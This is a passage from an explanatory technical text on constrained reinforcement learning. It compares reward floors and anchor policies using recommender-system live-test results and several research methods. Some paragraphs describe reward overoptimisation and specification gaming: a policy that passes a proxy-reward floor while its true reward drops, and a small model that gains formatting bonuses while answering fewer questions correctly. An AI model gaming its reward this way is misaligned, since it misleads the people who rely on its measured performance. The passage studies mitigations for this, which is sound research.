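Cai and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint on the video dataset. Watch time fell as the constraint became stronger. The other responses got worse when the constraint was very weak, as expected, but also when it was very strong. Staying closer to policies trained for likes and comments therefore did not always increase those responses. This may be because an average of several specialised policies can be good at none of their goals.

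#### Live results

The live test in the 2022 paper by Cai and colleagues gave each new method 5% of the platform's users and compared it with the existing system over one day.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weighted reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Separate estimates, fixed weights | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
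| Interactions only (the anchor) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |

The 2023 paper reports similar results for the two-stage method, with watch time up by 0.379% and shares by 3.376%. Changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions are statistically significant on this platform, according to the paper. By that standard, the method significantly increased watch time, shares and downloads, but the fall in comments was not significant.

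The system was useful enough for the company to launch it fully, but staying close to the anchor did not keep its performance from falling below the anchor's. The two-stage policy scored lower than its anchor on all three interactions, and its 1.7-point shortfall in shares exceeded the 1% threshold. A floor at the anchor's level would have rejected it. A floor at the existing system's level would have accepted its shares and downloads but not its measured comments. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how much the company values each response, which neither constraint determines.

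### What a floor requires

A floor requires reliable estimates of the true reward throughout training, because the estimated gap determines whether $\alpha$ rises or falls. If two policies each succeed about half the time, each needs about 800 attempts before a 5-point difference is twice its standard error. The gap is even harder to estimate when successes are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and its anchor once in 1,000. If each makes 1,000 attempts, there is a one-in-three chance that neither succeeds, which makes the estimated gap zero.

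HEPO reduces this burden by estimating the gap from both policies' attempts, using networks that predict future task reward. The updates to $\alpha$ were still unstable, so Lee and colleagues took the median of the last eight estimates. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) includes examples of both ways to measure performance against a fixed floor, in this case a 95% chance of reaching a goal. One training method counts outcomes in completed episodes, and the other uses a network's predictions from the starting states. Counting is noisy but does not depend on accurate predictions.

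Even an accurate measurement may come too late to guide individual actions. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) considers constraints that a program checks only at the end of a run. The training method then has to work out which of many earlier actions caused a violation. A single multiplier responds to the average violation, so it doesn't show which runs failed. A floor on average reward has the same limitation, since a policy can meet it by improving on easy problems while getting worse on hard ones.

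#### When only a proxy exists

A floor on proxy reward does not protect against overoptimisation. In the three-response example, the $\beta=0.5$ policy has a true reward well below the anchor's, but its proxy reward is about four times the anchor's, so it would easily pass a proxy floor and $\alpha$ would fall to zero. Judging performance with a second reward model would help only where that model does not share the proxy's errors.

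For a chatbot trained on people's preferences, regular human evaluation is the closest thing to a true-reward floor. Designers could ask people to compare the policy's answers with the anchor's and reject any checkpoint that loses too often. They would need 2,500 independent comparisons per checkpoint to reduce the standard error of a win rate near 50% to one percentage point. That may be affordable for a few checkpoints, but not for every update of $\alpha$. HEPO would also require training two language models at once, and Lee and colleagues name the memory needed as an obstacle.

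Sometimes designers can measure a cost that is tied to the true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a small world where the proxy reward deliberately differs from the true reward. It derives an identity showing that a hard cap on the measured cost guarantees a certain level of true performance. The identity is specific to that problem, and the training method uses a fixed penalty on the cost instead of enforcing the cap.

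Floors are easier to apply when a program can check each answer, as in mathematics. Designers may then be able to train on the true reward directly, but a floor could still help if they add other rewards. In the earlier GSM8K experiments, a small model gained formatting bonuses but gave fewer correct answers. A floor on accuracy would address that loss directly, whereas a KL penalty limits changes in both formatting and accuracy.
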